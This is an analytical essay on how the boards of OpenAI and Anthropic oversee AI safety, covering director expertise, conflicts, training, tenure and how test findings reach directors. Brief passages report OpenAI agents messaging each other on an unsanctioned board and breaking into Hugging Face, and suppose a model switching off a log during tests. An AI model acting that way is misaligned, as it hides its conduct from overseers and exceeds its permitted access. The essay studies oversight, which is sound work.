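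Hospitals are a closer comparison than banks, because their boards oversee harm to people. Jha and Epstein (2010), in *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care*, surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 American nonprofit hospitals. Fewer than half put quality of care among their board's top two priorities, and only a minority said their board had been trained in it. None of the chairs at poorly performing hospitals thought their hospital was worse than typical, and more than half thought it was better. These boards probably included people who could interpret mortality figures, but the chairs had either not looked at the figures or not compared them with those of other hospitals.

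*Hospital Board and Management Practices Are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance on Clinical Quality Metrics* (Tsai et al., 2015) combined surveys of hospitals in the United States and England. Managers monitored clinical quality better at hospitals whose boards paid more attention to it, and hospitals with better management gave better care. The study measured what boards did rather than who sat on them, so it does not show that adding a doctor helps. Its findings fit the idea that directors' knowledge helps when the board has made safety one of its goals.

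Both hospital studies cover a single point in time, so managers could be influencing boards instead of the reverse. Managers who already track infections carefully have good figures to show, and a board that receives them every month is likely to discuss them.

### Why companies' choice of directors muddies the evidence

Companies and directors choose each other, which makes it hard to tell what effect a director has. A company with honest managers may welcome a director who knows the business, while one with something to hide may prefer someone who doesn't, such as a retired senator. If the first company then reports cleaner accounts, the director may not be the reason. An expert who suspects trouble can also turn down the seat. Kang's *Board Structure, Director Expertise, and Advisory Role of Outside Directors* attributes much of the disagreement among studies of boards to this kind of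 selection.

Selection can also make experts look useless or harmful. Citigroup reportedly had no independent director with long experience in banking and finance before its huge mortgage losses, and it announced plans to find some afterwards. Someone comparing banks in 2009 might have found the new experts at the bank with the worst results.

Wang and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years, which removes the effect of constant differences between companies, such as a long-standing culture of honesty. They also used each year's board to predict the next year's accounts, so that the results could not be explained by companies appointing directors in response to a scandal. Neither step rules out a change that affects both the board and the accounts, such as a new chief executive who hires better directors and improves the accounting.

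The researchers therefore looked for something that would give a company more industry experts without otherwise affecting its accounts, and chose the number of nearby companies in the same broad industry but not the same narrow one. A maker of industrial chemicals with many paint and fertiliser companies nearby can easily find directors who know chemicals and don't work for a direct competitor. Using only the variation in expertise explained by this number, they still found that companies with more industry experts had cleaner accounts. The method fails if nearby companies affect the accounts in some other way, which they might, since companies in a cluster may share auditors, hire each other's accountants, and hear quickly when one of them is cheating.

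No comparable test is possible for AI developers. There are only a few, several are based in the same city, and they tend to change their boards when other things are also changing. OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI has fewer incidents in 2027, the reasons may include his appointment, the safeguards the company adopted that summer, and the interest of two attorneys general.

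### The directors of OpenAI and Anthropic

The table covers the 11 directors of the OpenAI Foundation and the six Anthropic directors whom Financial Express listed from the company's draft prospectus. Anthropic's seventh seat, one of the four that the trust fills, was vacant on October 7, 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's post.

The code "research" means the person has done AI research, and "software" means the person has founded a software or AI company, or led engineering at one, but has not done AI research. Safety-critical experience means a senior job developing or running something that can kill people if it fails and that needs a regulator's approval. Prior board service counts only at companies the director neither founded nor ran. Business ties are jobs, ownership or investments that link the director to the developer, its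 customers, suppliers or investors, or the market it sells into. A dash means no example is known, though one may exist.

| Director | Technical AI knowledge | Safety-critical industry | Prior company boards | Business ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, both boards** | | | | |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Software | – | Twitter | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Software | – | Reddit | Chief executive; invests in OpenAI partners and suppliers, including Helion Energy |
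| Adam D'Angelo | Software | – | Asana | Runs Quora, a major customer through its Poe platform |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | – | Drug development | Facebook, Procter & Gamble, Pfizer | – |
| Paul Nakasone | – | – (led US Cyber Command) | – | – |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | – | – | Goldman Sachs | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| Nicole Seligman | – | – | Paramount | – |
| David Vélez | – | – | – | Runs Nubank, a customer |
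| Robin Vince | – | – | – | Runs BNY, a customer |
| **OpenAI, Foundation only** | | | | |
| Zico Kolter | Research | – | – | Co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests the security of AI models |
| Paul Christiano | Research | – | – | Worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 |
| **Anthropic** | | | | |
| Dario Amodei | Research | – | – | Chief executive and co-founder |
| Daniela Amodei | Software | – | – | President and co-founder |
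| Yasmin Razavi | – | – | – | Partner at Spark Capital, an investor in Anthropic |
| Reed Hastings | Software | – | Microsoft, Facebook, Bloomberg | – |
| Chris Liddell | – | – | Xero | – |
| Vas Narasimhan | – | Drug development | – | Runs Novartis; Anthropic is expanding into drug discovery |

Three of the 17 directors have done AI research, but none is an outside director with a vote on the board of the company that builds the models. Kolter and Christiano attend the PBC's meetings only as observers. The only researcher on Anthropic's board is Dario Amodei, whom the board is supposed to oversee. If he tells the other directors that a worrying test result is an artefact of the test, none of them has the research background to judge the claim themselves, though they can ask Anthropic's staff or an outside expert.

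Two of the 17 have worked in a safety-critical industry by this rule, both in medicine. Narasimhan sits on Anthropic's safety and risk committee with Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard. When Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment, it emphasised that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. That experience may be useful because most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so someone who has run drug development has seen many expensive products stopped by disappointing data. But a drug regulator can refuse approval whatever the company thinks. No regulator in the United States licenses AI models in the same way, so Narasimhan would have to supply some of that pressure himself.

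The trust's chair, Buddy Shah, gave broader reasons for choosing Hastings, citing his leadership, his philanthropy and his commitment to addressing AI's "societal challenges", according to Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings has also served on the boards of other large technology companies. Filling the trust's vacant seat would be the easiest way to add an outside director who understands the models.

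OpenAI has recently recruited directors from finance. The three newest members of the PBC's board are Ogunlesi, whom OpenAI (2025) introduced as an expert in infrastructure, finance and strategy, and the heads of two banks. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* describes the bankers' appointment as preparation for a possible public listing and relays a Wall Street Journal report that Vince would chair the audit committee. A company preparing to sell shares to the public needs directors with financial experience. They can also help with safety if they bring a banker's habit of asking what happens in the worst case, but their careers would not have taught them much about AI models.

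### Business ties and the meaning of "independent"

According to Not For Private Gain, six of OpenAI's directors have commercial ties to the company or its market: Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. All six sit on the PBC's nine-member board. If only managers are considered not independent, eight of the nine directors are independent. If all six ties are disqualifying, only three directors are independent, and OpenAI has broken its promise to have an independent majority.

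The restructuring agreements let the PBC's board decide whether an outside relationship compromises a director's independence. The directors therefore judge one another's independence, and most of them have outside relationships of their own. OpenAI has not published the standard it uses or said which directors it counts as independent.

The allegation against Vélez and Vince is that their companies, Nubank and BNY, are big enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website, which may create a conflict of interest. Neither OpenAI nor the two men appear to have replied publicly. When they joined, the OpenAI Foundation described Vélez as an entrepreneur who had made banking simpler and cheaper, and quoted Vince on the need for "strong governance, and responsible deployment".

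It is hard to say how much a customer tie matters without knowing the size of the contracts. A customer doesn't earn more when OpenAI does, so Vélez and Vince have less reason to protect its revenue than an investor would. But a bank that has built its service around OpenAI's models wants the next one on time, and its chief executive may not want to antagonise an important supplier. Banks are also prime targets for hackers, which gives both men a reason to worry about a model that is good at breaking into computer systems. Taylor's tie seems more serious to me than theirs, since Sierra builds its product with OpenAI's models.

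Two Anthropic directors have similar possible conflicts of interest. Razavi is a general partner at Spark Capital, as Asia Today noted, and her firm gains when Anthropic's value rises. Narasimhan joined the board in April 2026, the same month Anthropic bought a biotechnology start-up, Coefficient Bio, for $400 million in stock. Novartis could become a customer of Anthropic's drug-discovery business, a partner or a competitor. Narasimhan's job at Novartis gives him both his expertise and his possible conflict, as is common among directors who still work in their fields.

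### Specialists, generalists and Paul Christiano

A specialist can ask questions that would not occur to other directors. Suppose managers report that a model refused to help with a cyberattack in 98% of attempts. A specialist would ask how many attempts an attacker gets, whereas a generalist may be reassured by the figure. If each attempt is independent and succeeds 2% of the time, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The specialist would also know that attackers share methods, so the success rate is likely to rise after release.

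Specialists have drawbacks too. They have usually spent their careers among people who believe the technology is worth building, and they may not question methods that everyone in the field uses. The people who best understand AI models have mostly worked for a developer, sold services to one, or founded a company that does. Other directors may also stop thinking about safety and leave it to the specialist. On a committee of four generalists and one specialist, this can easily mean that nobody catches the specialist's mistakes.

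OpenAI's Foundation put Christiano on its Safety and Security Committee alongside Kolter, so the committee now has two AI researchers who can check each other. Christiano did foundational work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgments of their answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI in line with human interests. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body where he has worked on evaluating frontier models.

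In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years, figures he described as subjective beliefs rather than the output of a model. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

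Christiano's statement also suggests that he shares some views with the people he oversees. He expects that AI systems able to automate AI research could bring about superintelligence within months, and he wrote that a post on this by OpenAI's chief scientist resonated with him. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could greatly reduce the risk "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". Someone who thinks no company should build such systems would not have taken the seat. If Christiano and OpenAI's researchers are wrong about where the danger lies, he is less likely than an outsider to notice, and a committee that follows him could give too little time to more ordinary harms, such as what chatbots do to teenagers.

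He worked at OpenAI until 2021, so he knows the company from the inside, though mostly as it was before ChatGPT. Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, described his post there as a member of the technical staff. His later government work makes his knowledge much more current. He also has ties to Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. He wrote several papers with Dario Amodei and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, until he left for the government in 2024. The field is small enough that almost anyone with his knowledge would have a similar history.

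Christiano's government post creates the clearest conflict of interest, because CAISI evaluates the models of OpenAI and its competitors. The OpenAI Foundation said in a footnote that, as a government adviser, he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents him from favoring OpenAI's models over its competitors' in his government work, but CAISI also loses his help with evaluations, one of the main things he worked on there.

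The recusal covers his government work. The announcement includes no subjects on which he will step aside at OpenAI and no guidance on how he should treat confidential information he may have learned about other developers' models. His colleagues at CAISI may also find it awkward to criticise a company whose safety committee includes one of their advisers.

OpenAI could have avoided this conflict of interest by choosing someone with no connection to the field, but that person would have had to trust the managers or Kolter on what the test results meant. The other committee members can reduce the risk of relying on a conflicted specialist by asking him to explain his reasoning in terms they can follow, and by getting a second opinion when a decision depends on his judgment alone.

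## How new and experienced directors learn the job

Paul Christiano and Reed Hastings both had a lot to learn as new directors, but mostly about different things. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he probably knew more about how AI models fail than most of his fellow directors, but he had no known record of serving on the board of a company that he did not found or run. Hastings had been a director of Microsoft and Facebook before he joined Anthropic's board, but he had never done AI research.

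A new director may have to learn:

- **The role.** She needs to know what directors decide and what they leave to managers, and how to question a chief executive without trying to do his job.
- **The company and its hazards.** This covers how the company makes money, who decides what, what has gone wrong before and what could go wrong next.
- **The board's unwritten norms.** On some boards people disagree openly in the meeting, and on others they phone the chair the night before.

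A first-time director usually has to learn the role, the company and the board's norms. An experienced director knows the role but still has to learn the other two, which her colleagues may forget because she seems prepared. She may also bring habits from boards where the hazards were different. Someone who has spent ten years on the boards of consumer software companies has watched them release many faulty products and fix them within days. Releasing early and patching later is reasonable for a shopping app, but not for a model that could help someone break into a power company's systems before the patch arrives.

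Most of the evidence on how directors learn comes from ordinary companies and nonprofits, so it applies to AI developers largely by analogy.

### A role without a job description

Even people who have sat on many boards disagree about what directors are for. *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, a June 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky, gives an unusually frank account of this. Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021, and was on five boards when he wrote the essay. He names no organisation, and people from more than one organisation thought the draft was about theirs. He guesses that about half of the essay also applies to companies. It applies most directly to the OpenAI Foundation, which is a nonprofit.

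According to Karnofsky, a nonprofit's directors have complete power over it, spend a few hours a year on it, and often know almost nothing about it. When he interviewed prospective directors, he asked when they would defer to a chief executive and how they would judge the chief executive's performance. Most had no answer and asked him what he thought. He looked for a standard guide for directors, skimmed about ten books, and found one he liked, which was about company boards. Most of the boards he had seen either micromanaged the chief executive or approved whatever the chief executive suggested.

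The closest thing to a shared view that Karnofsky found came from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who compares a board's attitude to its chief executive to a traffic light. Green means the chief executive decides and the directors advise. Red means the directors know they need a new chief executive. Yellow means they are unsure, and Hoffman thinks they should then agree on how long to stay unsure and what would resolve their doubts, because a chief executive cannot run the company under open-ended suspicion.

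Hoffman's scheme is sensible advice for judging a person, but a safety committee mostly judges models. Its members may have full confidence in the chief executive and still want to delay a release by a month. Both the chief executive and a director who learned the job from Hoffman's scheme could easily mistake that for a vote of no confidence.

Karnofsky thinks that even when an organisation is running well, directors should lead on reviewing the chief executive, on choosing and reviewing directors, on any decision that would reduce the board's own powers, and on risks that a future chief executive could not undo. He wants them to stay out of the way on everything else. An organisation can go years without a serious question of this kind, so a good director may have to go along with the chief executive for a long time and still be ready for a fight. Directors who face such a question only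 once in six years will find it hard to get better at handling them.

His examples of irreversible risk are mostly risks to the organisation, such as a financial decision that raises its chance of going bust by ten percentage points. At a frontier AI developer, it seems natural to include irreversible harm to outsiders, but then a serious question comes up with every major model, and the director has much less time to simply go along with decisions.

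### Induction

Induction usually starts with documents and meetings with senior managers. It is easier to organise than the other ways directors learn, but many companies still don't provide it. The governance data firm Equilar and three partners surveyed 176 American public companies for *Assessing First-Time Director Success* (2023). They defined a first-time director as someone new to *public* company boards, so the term includes people with long experience on private ones. About 65% of the companies had a formal, documented induction for first-time directors and 34% did not. Among companies worth over $100 billion, 83% had one.

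The general counsel or corporate secretary led the process at 56% of the companies, the chair at 11%, and the chief executive at another 11%. A company's lawyer is a good choice to explain fiduciary duties but a less obvious one to explain which of the company's safety tests are weak. The lawyer also normally works for the chief executive, whom the new director will oversee.

About three-quarters of respondents agreed that their first-time directors contributed meaningfully within a year. Equilar reported that the other 23% had "expressed concern", although most of them seem to have chosen the neutral answer. Nearly half of respondents were general counsels or corporate secretaries, many of whom were presumably rating their own programmes.

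Most new directors don't get an induction tailored to them. *Enhancing New Director Performance and Impact*, by Russell Reynolds Associates, a search firm that recruits directors, found that 58% had gone through a standard programme and 24% a customised one. A standard programme at OpenAI would cover things some directors already know, such as language models for Christiano, an AI researcher, and audit committees for Robin Vince, who runs a bank. The firm was also concerned that new directors did not routinely get to know the head of internal audit, whose job is to find problems that other managers have missed. The equivalent at an AI developer would be directors not meeting the people who test the models.

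In September and October 2020, researchers interviewed 15 women who sat on company boards in South Africa, in mining, banking, healthcare and other industries. Most described induction as one or two sessions, and some thought the company ran them to satisfy a requirement. None could say what it would mean to have finished learning, and their companies did not check whether they had. Several felt that others expected them to know what they were doing already, which makes it awkward to ask basic questions. Even so, 11 of the 15 found some value in the process. The group was small, and the researchers found participants partly through one another, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common these experiences are. No men took part, so the interviews also cannot show which difficulties were particular to women.

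Experienced directors may choose to skip induction. Some consider themselves too busy or too experienced to need it, according to Spencer Stuart, another search firm. They don't need the part that explains a director's role, but if they skip the sessions they also miss the part they need most, which covers the company's own hazards.

#### The yearly course for OpenAI's directors

The only training OpenAI requires of its directors is a yearly course for those who sit on both boards. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the course is meant to ensure that "their duties are to the mission, not to private or other interests".

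The course should help, because these directors may discuss a model's price and then, minutes later, its safety, where investors' interests no longer count. Repeating it each year also makes sense, because people forget rules they rarely use.

The required course covers only the director's role and has no set length, syllabus or test. The memorandum does not require any director to learn about AI safety. Kolter and Christiano do not have to attend the course because each sits on only one board. The PBC's compliance chief, who is one of the teachers, may teach it very well, but he is an odd choice to tell directors how far to go in resisting his own colleagues.

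### Committee work and visits

Directors learn about hazards better in committees than in full board meetings. Committees are smaller, discuss the subject at every meeting, and deal directly with the managers who do the work. A director who has reviewed the test results for four releases in a row may notice when a familiar measure is missing from the fifth, but someone who sees such results once a year will not. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found that industry experts affected company accounts only when they sat on the audit committee.

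Karnofsky recommends that directors divide the work explicitly, because otherwise each assumes that someone else is covering a given subject. He accepts that the other directors will then follow that subject much less closely. A new director who works this way learns one part of the company well but may never learn the others.

OpenAI has partly avoided this for Kolter, the SSC's chair. He observes the PBC's board and may also attend its committees' meetings and receive the information the board regularly gets. He can therefore learn about the commercial pressure behind a launch as well as its test results. But the material takes a lot of time to read, and he also has another job.

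The South African directors thought site visits and one-on-one meetings with managers were crucial. Visits are clearly useful at a food company like Blue Bell, whose directors could have walked through plants where inspectors had been finding dirty conditions for years. An AI developer's directors would learn very little from touring a data centre, and more from spending an afternoon with the company's testers, watching them try to make a model misbehave and reading the full transcripts. They would then have a more definite idea of what a figure such as "refused in 98% of attempts" means.

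Visits can also make staff less wary of the board. Karnofsky wrote that employees often find directors mysterious or frightening, and so tell them little. He had seen some improvement when one director was assigned to talk to staff regularly and could promise them confidentiality. Holding office hours and attending company events also helped.

### Mentoring

A board's norms are usually unwritten, so new directors mostly learn them from colleagues. In Equilar's survey, 29% of companies assigned new directors a mentor, and most of those companies thought it effective. In Corporate Board Member's *Five Steps To Improve New Director Performance and Impact*, only 6% of new directors said they had a mentor, and the benefit they most often mentioned was insight into the board's culture. The two figures don't show a trend, because Equilar asked companies and the other survey asked directors. A company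 may count someone as a mentor when the new director does not.

*Access Denied* (McDonald and Westphal, 2013) examined what sitting directors teach first-time directors, and whom they teach, at 2,000 of the largest American companies. The norm studied was that outside directors should avoid exercising independent control over the company's strategy. The table gives the gaps between groups as reported in *Women and minority corporate directors lack mentoring* (2013), a summary from Westphal's university, the University of Michigan.

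| Advice from a sitting director | Racial minorities, compared with white men | Women, compared with white men |
|---|---|---|
| Get the chief executive's permission before raising concerns about strategy or policy in a formal meeting | 72% less likely to receive it | 54% less likely |
| Directors should give the chief executive advice and information, not exercise control | 69% less likely | 49% less likely |

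Newcomers who missed this advice were more likely to break the norm without knowing it existed, and colleagues judged their later contributions with that mistake in mind. The lack of mentoring made a first-time director 57% less likely to be invited to join a second board within two years. Ability does not seem to explain the gap. According to The Fiscal Times' *Why White Males Still Rule Boardrooms* (2013), minority first-time directors had more management experience and higher peer ratings for strategic insight than white men in the same position.

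McDonald and Westphal were mainly concerned with unfairness, and their findings on it are striking, but what mentors teach is at least as worrying for safety oversight. A well-mentored director learns to ask the chief executive's permission before she raises a concern about him in front of the board, which can overrule him. Having to ask affects whether she raises the concern at all. A director who was never mentored might be more useful in the week before a launch, if her colleagues still listened to her.

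Telling the chief executive about a question a few days before a board meeting can improve the discussion, because it gives him time to bring the test data and the person who understands it. A mentor can teach a new director to give this notice without teaching her to ask permission, but she may miss the difference unless he explains it.

The 57% figure also needs careful interpretation because sitting directors may choose to mentor people they already like, who would probably get more invitations anyway. Invitations to a second board measure how well a director gets on with other directors, so someone who had forced three justified delays on an unwilling chief executive might receive very few.

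OpenAI and Anthropic could pair directors to mentor each other. The directors who understand AI models best have, as far as is known, little experience on other companies' boards, while Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Hastings and others have plenty. In a pair from the same safety committee, the experienced board member could teach the other how to do a director's job and learn about the hazards of AI in return. Of the companies in Equilar's survey that assigned mentors, 73% did not match them by committee.

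### Correction after a misstep

Directors are often not told about their mistakes, which is partly how most people learn a job. Karnofsky was not sure he had ever seen a board with a regular process for reviewing each member's performance. If a new director talks too long about the wrong subject, the others may just stay politely silent, and she may find two years later that nobody asks for her opinion.

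Some new directors correct their own habits. In *First-time directors face social pressures as boards diversify* (MacLellan, 2022), Samantha Holroyd, an energy executive, recalls introducing a point on her first board by saying she lacked the others' background on the topic. She decided never to do it again, because everyone already knew she had not been there ten years earlier, and she did not need to justify asking a question, particularly one that nobody else might have asked.

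New directors get contradictory advice about speaking up. Peter Gleason of the National Association of Corporate Directors told MacLellan that they used to listen for several meetings before joining in, but can no longer wait that long. In Equilar's survey, 42% of respondents said contributing too little was a main reason first-time directors fail, while 23% chose talking too much without adding value. But 37% chose poor cultural fit, which is a greater risk for directors who speak up before they know the board's norms.

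In Korn Ferry's *The Real Boardroom Learning Curve*, Flo Falayi, a partner at the search firm, suggests that after a difficult vote, an experienced director should sit down with a new one and explain what was really going on. This would suit a safety committee well, because a new member who has just watched her colleagues approve a model after forty minutes cannot tell whether they were satisfied with the evidence, tired, or relying on the chair.

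Informal correction, however, can teach new directors good manners without making them any better at oversight. Colleagues notice rudeness at once, but they notice that a director failed to ask a question only if they had thought of it themselves. To get better at oversight, directors need to go back over old decisions and ask what they approved a year ago, what they believed about it at the time, and what happened after the release.

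### What long service adds and takes away

If directors learn on the job, boards should improve as their members serve longer, at least for a while. In *Zombie Board*, Huang and Hilary (2018) tested this on 2,222 large and medium-sized American companies, using data from 1998 to 2010. They compared the average tenure of each company's outside directors with its Tobin's Q, which is roughly the company's market value divided by the value of its assets.

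Their model estimates Q in one year from the board's average tenure T in the year before, controlling for many other characteristics of the company, the board and the chief executive. It includes both *b₁T* and *b₂T²*, so the relationship can be curved. If *b₁* is positive and *b₂* is negative, value rises with tenure up to *T = −b₁/(2b₂)* and then falls. They found this pattern, with a peak at about ten years. Average board tenure in the sample was 8.2 years.

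The effect is modest. As average tenure rises from five years to seven, predicted Q rises from 1.697 to 1.720, or a little over 1%. Going from thirteen years down to eleven raises it by about half as much. Boards above eleven years trailed those between eight and eleven by more than boards below eight did.

Huang and Hilary explain the rise by knowledge and the fall by lost independence. Directors gradually learn how the company works, and meanwhile they grow closer to the managers, until the closeness costs more than further learning adds. The researchers could not watch either process directly, but they found the same rise and fall in the quality of acquisitions, financial reporting and chief executives' pay. Where the two processes should matter most, the results also mostly fit:

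- Short tenure did more harm at companies that outsiders found hard to understand, measured by how few analysts followed them and how inaccurate or divided the analysts' forecasts were. This held in all six of the comparisons.
- Long tenure did more harm where the chief executive was powerful, meaning a founder, the board's chair, or someone long in the job. This held in five of six.

A struggling company might keep its directors longer because it finds it hard to recruit new ones. To address this, the researchers looked at 151 directors who died suddenly, for example of heart attacks or in accidents. Losing its longest-serving member moves a board's average tenure towards the ten-year peak if the average was fourteen years, but further from it if the average was six. Over three days, share prices rose by about 1% after deaths that moved a board towards the peak and fell by 1.4% after deaths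 that moved it away. This is fairly good evidence that tenure itself matters to investors, although it rests on a small number of deaths.

A company's market value doesn't reflect harm to people who don't own shares, unless investors expect the company to pay for it. If a board approves a risky model that sells well, its market value goes up. The director tenure that is best for shareholders could therefore be too long or too short for safety. Growing deference to managers is probably bad for both shareholders and safety, but a director who remembers the last near miss may be worth more to the public than to investors.

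AI developers meet both conditions that made tenure matter more. Their products are hard for outsiders to understand, so new directors should be at a particular disadvantage. Founders run both OpenAI and Anthropic, so long-serving directors should be at particular risk of deferring to them. For now, directors being new is the larger problem. Three of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors joined in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI only in 2020, so no one could have served on its board for close to ten years.

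Most boards meet in person on only 8 to 12 days a year, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Enhancing Director Performance and Impact* (2018). At ten days a year, a director who reaches the ten-year peak of Huang and Hilary's curve has spent 100 days with her colleagues, which is less than half a working year.

Some of what a director learns on the job will go out of date. Detailed knowledge of how the company tested a model two generations ago may not be worth much. Knowledge of the people involved lasts longer. A director who has been through several launches knows which managers' assurances turned out to be right and which teams tend to find problems late, and she can use that knowledge when overseeing a model she barely understands.

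### Directors with several seats

Directors can also gain experience by sitting on several boards at once, though the usual objection is that this leaves them too little attention for any of them. *Are Busy Boards Detrimental?* (Field, Lowry and Mkrtchyan, 2011) examined companies that had just listed their shares. Among those with venture capital backing, 49% had busy boards, in which many directors hold several seats, and the paper found no evidence that these boards did any harm. Busy directors had more experience and better contacts than others. One executive defended a director who sat on 19 other boards by saying that twenty minutes with him was worth hours with someone less experienced.

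In the published version from 2013, Field and colleagues reported that busy boards increased the value of newly listed companies. They suggested that busy directors may be weaker monitors but excellent advisers, and that newly listed companies mostly need advice. The benefits were smallest at Forbes 500 companies, which probably need monitoring more.

Anthropic belongs in both groups because it is newly listed but already a giant. A director with four other board seats may be ideal for advising it on dealing with shareholders. But deciding whether a model is safe to release is monitoring, and the study, whose main measure was again the company's value, gives no reason to prefer such a director for that. The researchers also argue that a company's insiders would not choose busy directors if doing so caused much harm, because the insiders would bear it themselves, but this argument fails when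 the harm falls on outsiders.

A full-time job elsewhere can distract a director even more than other board seats. About a third of directors are executives at other companies, according to *When asking a busy person can backfire*, an account by the W. P. Carey School of Business of research by Stein and Zhao. Stein and Zhao compared the same directors at different times, reasoning that directors have less attention for a part-time post when their own company is in trouble.

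This could matter a good deal at OpenAI, where Vélez and Vince both run banks. If criminals used an OpenAI model to attack banks, both men would have to respond at their own companies. The OpenAI board would lose much of their attention when it needed to decide whether to withdraw the model, and when their knowledge of banks would be most useful.

### When the hazard changes between meetings

Karnofsky suggested that a full board might reserve about an hour each year to discuss irreversible risks, and more if at least a third of its members think something is a big deal. That may be enough for a charity, but problems at an AI developer can escalate between board meetings. Between May 12 and mid-July 2026, OpenAI's agents went from passing messages to each other on an unsanctioned message board to breaking into Hugging Face. A board that met in early May and again in early August would not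 have met during any of this.

New directors need to keep learning about the hazard after induction. Laryssa Topolnytsky of the search firm Heidrick & Struggles told MacLellan that, to build relationships, new directors should arrange at least one individual meeting before and after every board meeting in their first year. Safety committee members could do the same with the head of testing, and they would have good reason to continue after the first year.

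Even this would not have been enough that summer. Vélez and Vince joined the board in July, the month of the break-in. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI had noticed the agents' messages as early as May but did not understand what they meant. If staff had briefed the two men in June, the briefing would have been wrong about the test environment because the staff themselves misunderstood it.

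## How safety information reaches the board

Directors of an AI developer learn about its models mostly from other people. Someone has to notice a problem, understand it and decide it is worth a director's time, and others then decide how to describe it.

### From a tester to a director

If a tester finds an unreleased model switching off a log in 3 of 400 test runs, she first has to decide whether the model did something worrying or the test was broken. Tests break often, and if she files the finding as a bug, it probably goes no further. If she reports it, her team lead sees it among dozens of other oddities and may wait for more cases before passing it on.

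At OpenAI, the finding might then go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, this group judges whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group may conclude that the log does not show the model crossing a threshold. Even if the group is right, the directors could remain unaware of the finding.

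An executive then writes the summary for the board. He may call the behaviour "rare", since it happened in less than 1% of runs, and add that engineers are working on a fix. But if staff run the model 10,000 times a day, a rate of 0.75% means 75 missing logs a day. Although nobody has lied and everyone's choices were defensible, the summary reaches the director only when the board meets, as one line among a hundred pages.

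OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has received its information mainly from the managers it oversees. In 2024 OpenAI agreed that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. A problem found in internal testing months before a launch might not trigger a briefing.

The Preparedness Framework covers models that OpenAI uses only internally. But Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, before the restructuring. The framework therefore does not reflect that the SSC now belongs to the nonprofit's board or that the committee can require safeguards, so an employee who consulted it to find out whom to warn would get an outdated answer.

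### Why a stricter board can know less

A chief executive may also hold back bad news on purpose. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models when a chief executive would do so.

Their board has two jobs, monitoring the chief executive and advising him. He wants to pursue some projects that shareholders would not choose. If the monitoring succeeds, the board in effect picks the project, and he loses the benefits of control. If the monitoring fails, he picks the project and the board advises him. The board gives better advice if he has told it what he knows, but the same information helps it monitor him. An independent board monitors harder, so he risks more by informing it.

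A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this can tip. Suppose good advice is worth *A* = 2 to the chief executive and losing control costs him *L* = 10. Telling the board raises the chance that it takes control from *p₀* to *p₁*, and he gets the advice only if it doesn't take control. He tells the board if

*(1 − p₁)A > (p₁ − p₀)L*

With a friendly board, talking might raise the chance that the board takes control from 5% to 10%. The left side is then 1.8 and the right side 0.5, so the CEO talks. With a strict board, talking might raise the chance from 20% to 50%. The left side is then 1 and the right side 3, so he keeps quiet. The strict board still takes control more often (20% of the time instead of 10%), but without knowing what he knows. Adams and Ferreira concluded that a board friendly to management can be the best one for a company.

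Some chief executives seem to see their boards as a threat. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) notes that people usually worry about directors who side with managers uncritically, but that some chief executives consider their directors overly aggressive and mainly interested in their own reputations. A chief executive who expects the safety committee to respond to every odd test result with a month's delay has a reason to report fewer of those results.

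#### Where the assumptions fail

The argument for a friendly board depends on the chief executive wanting its advice. He may not want advice on safety, because he employs researchers who know more about models than most directors do. If the advice has no value to him (*A* is zero), he will share information with neither a friendly board nor an independent one, so a company that chose a friendly board gets weaker monitoring and no more disclosure. OpenAI's Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano might give useful advice, so appointing specialists could encourage disclosure as well as improve the board's judgment.

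The model also has a single board that both monitors and advises management. Adams and Ferreira compare this with two-board systems, which OpenAI resembles on paper because the Foundation's committee monitors safety while the PBC's board can advise on the business. But nine people sit on both boards, so when Sam Altman confides in the PBC's directors, he is mostly talking to people who will also review him as directors of the Foundation.

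The most important assumption for AI developers is that the board learns what the chief executive knows only if he reveals it. *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010) studies a setting in which the board may also have private information. In this model, the chief executive can say anything without direct penalty, and the directors must decide whether to believe him.

The simplified version above can also allow for a second source. Let *q* be the chance that the board learns the news some other way, in which case it advises him or takes control just as if he had told it. Let *F* be what he suffers if it finds out that he kept the news back. He now tells the board if

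*(1 − q)[(1 − p₁)A − (p₁ − p₀)L] + qF > 0*

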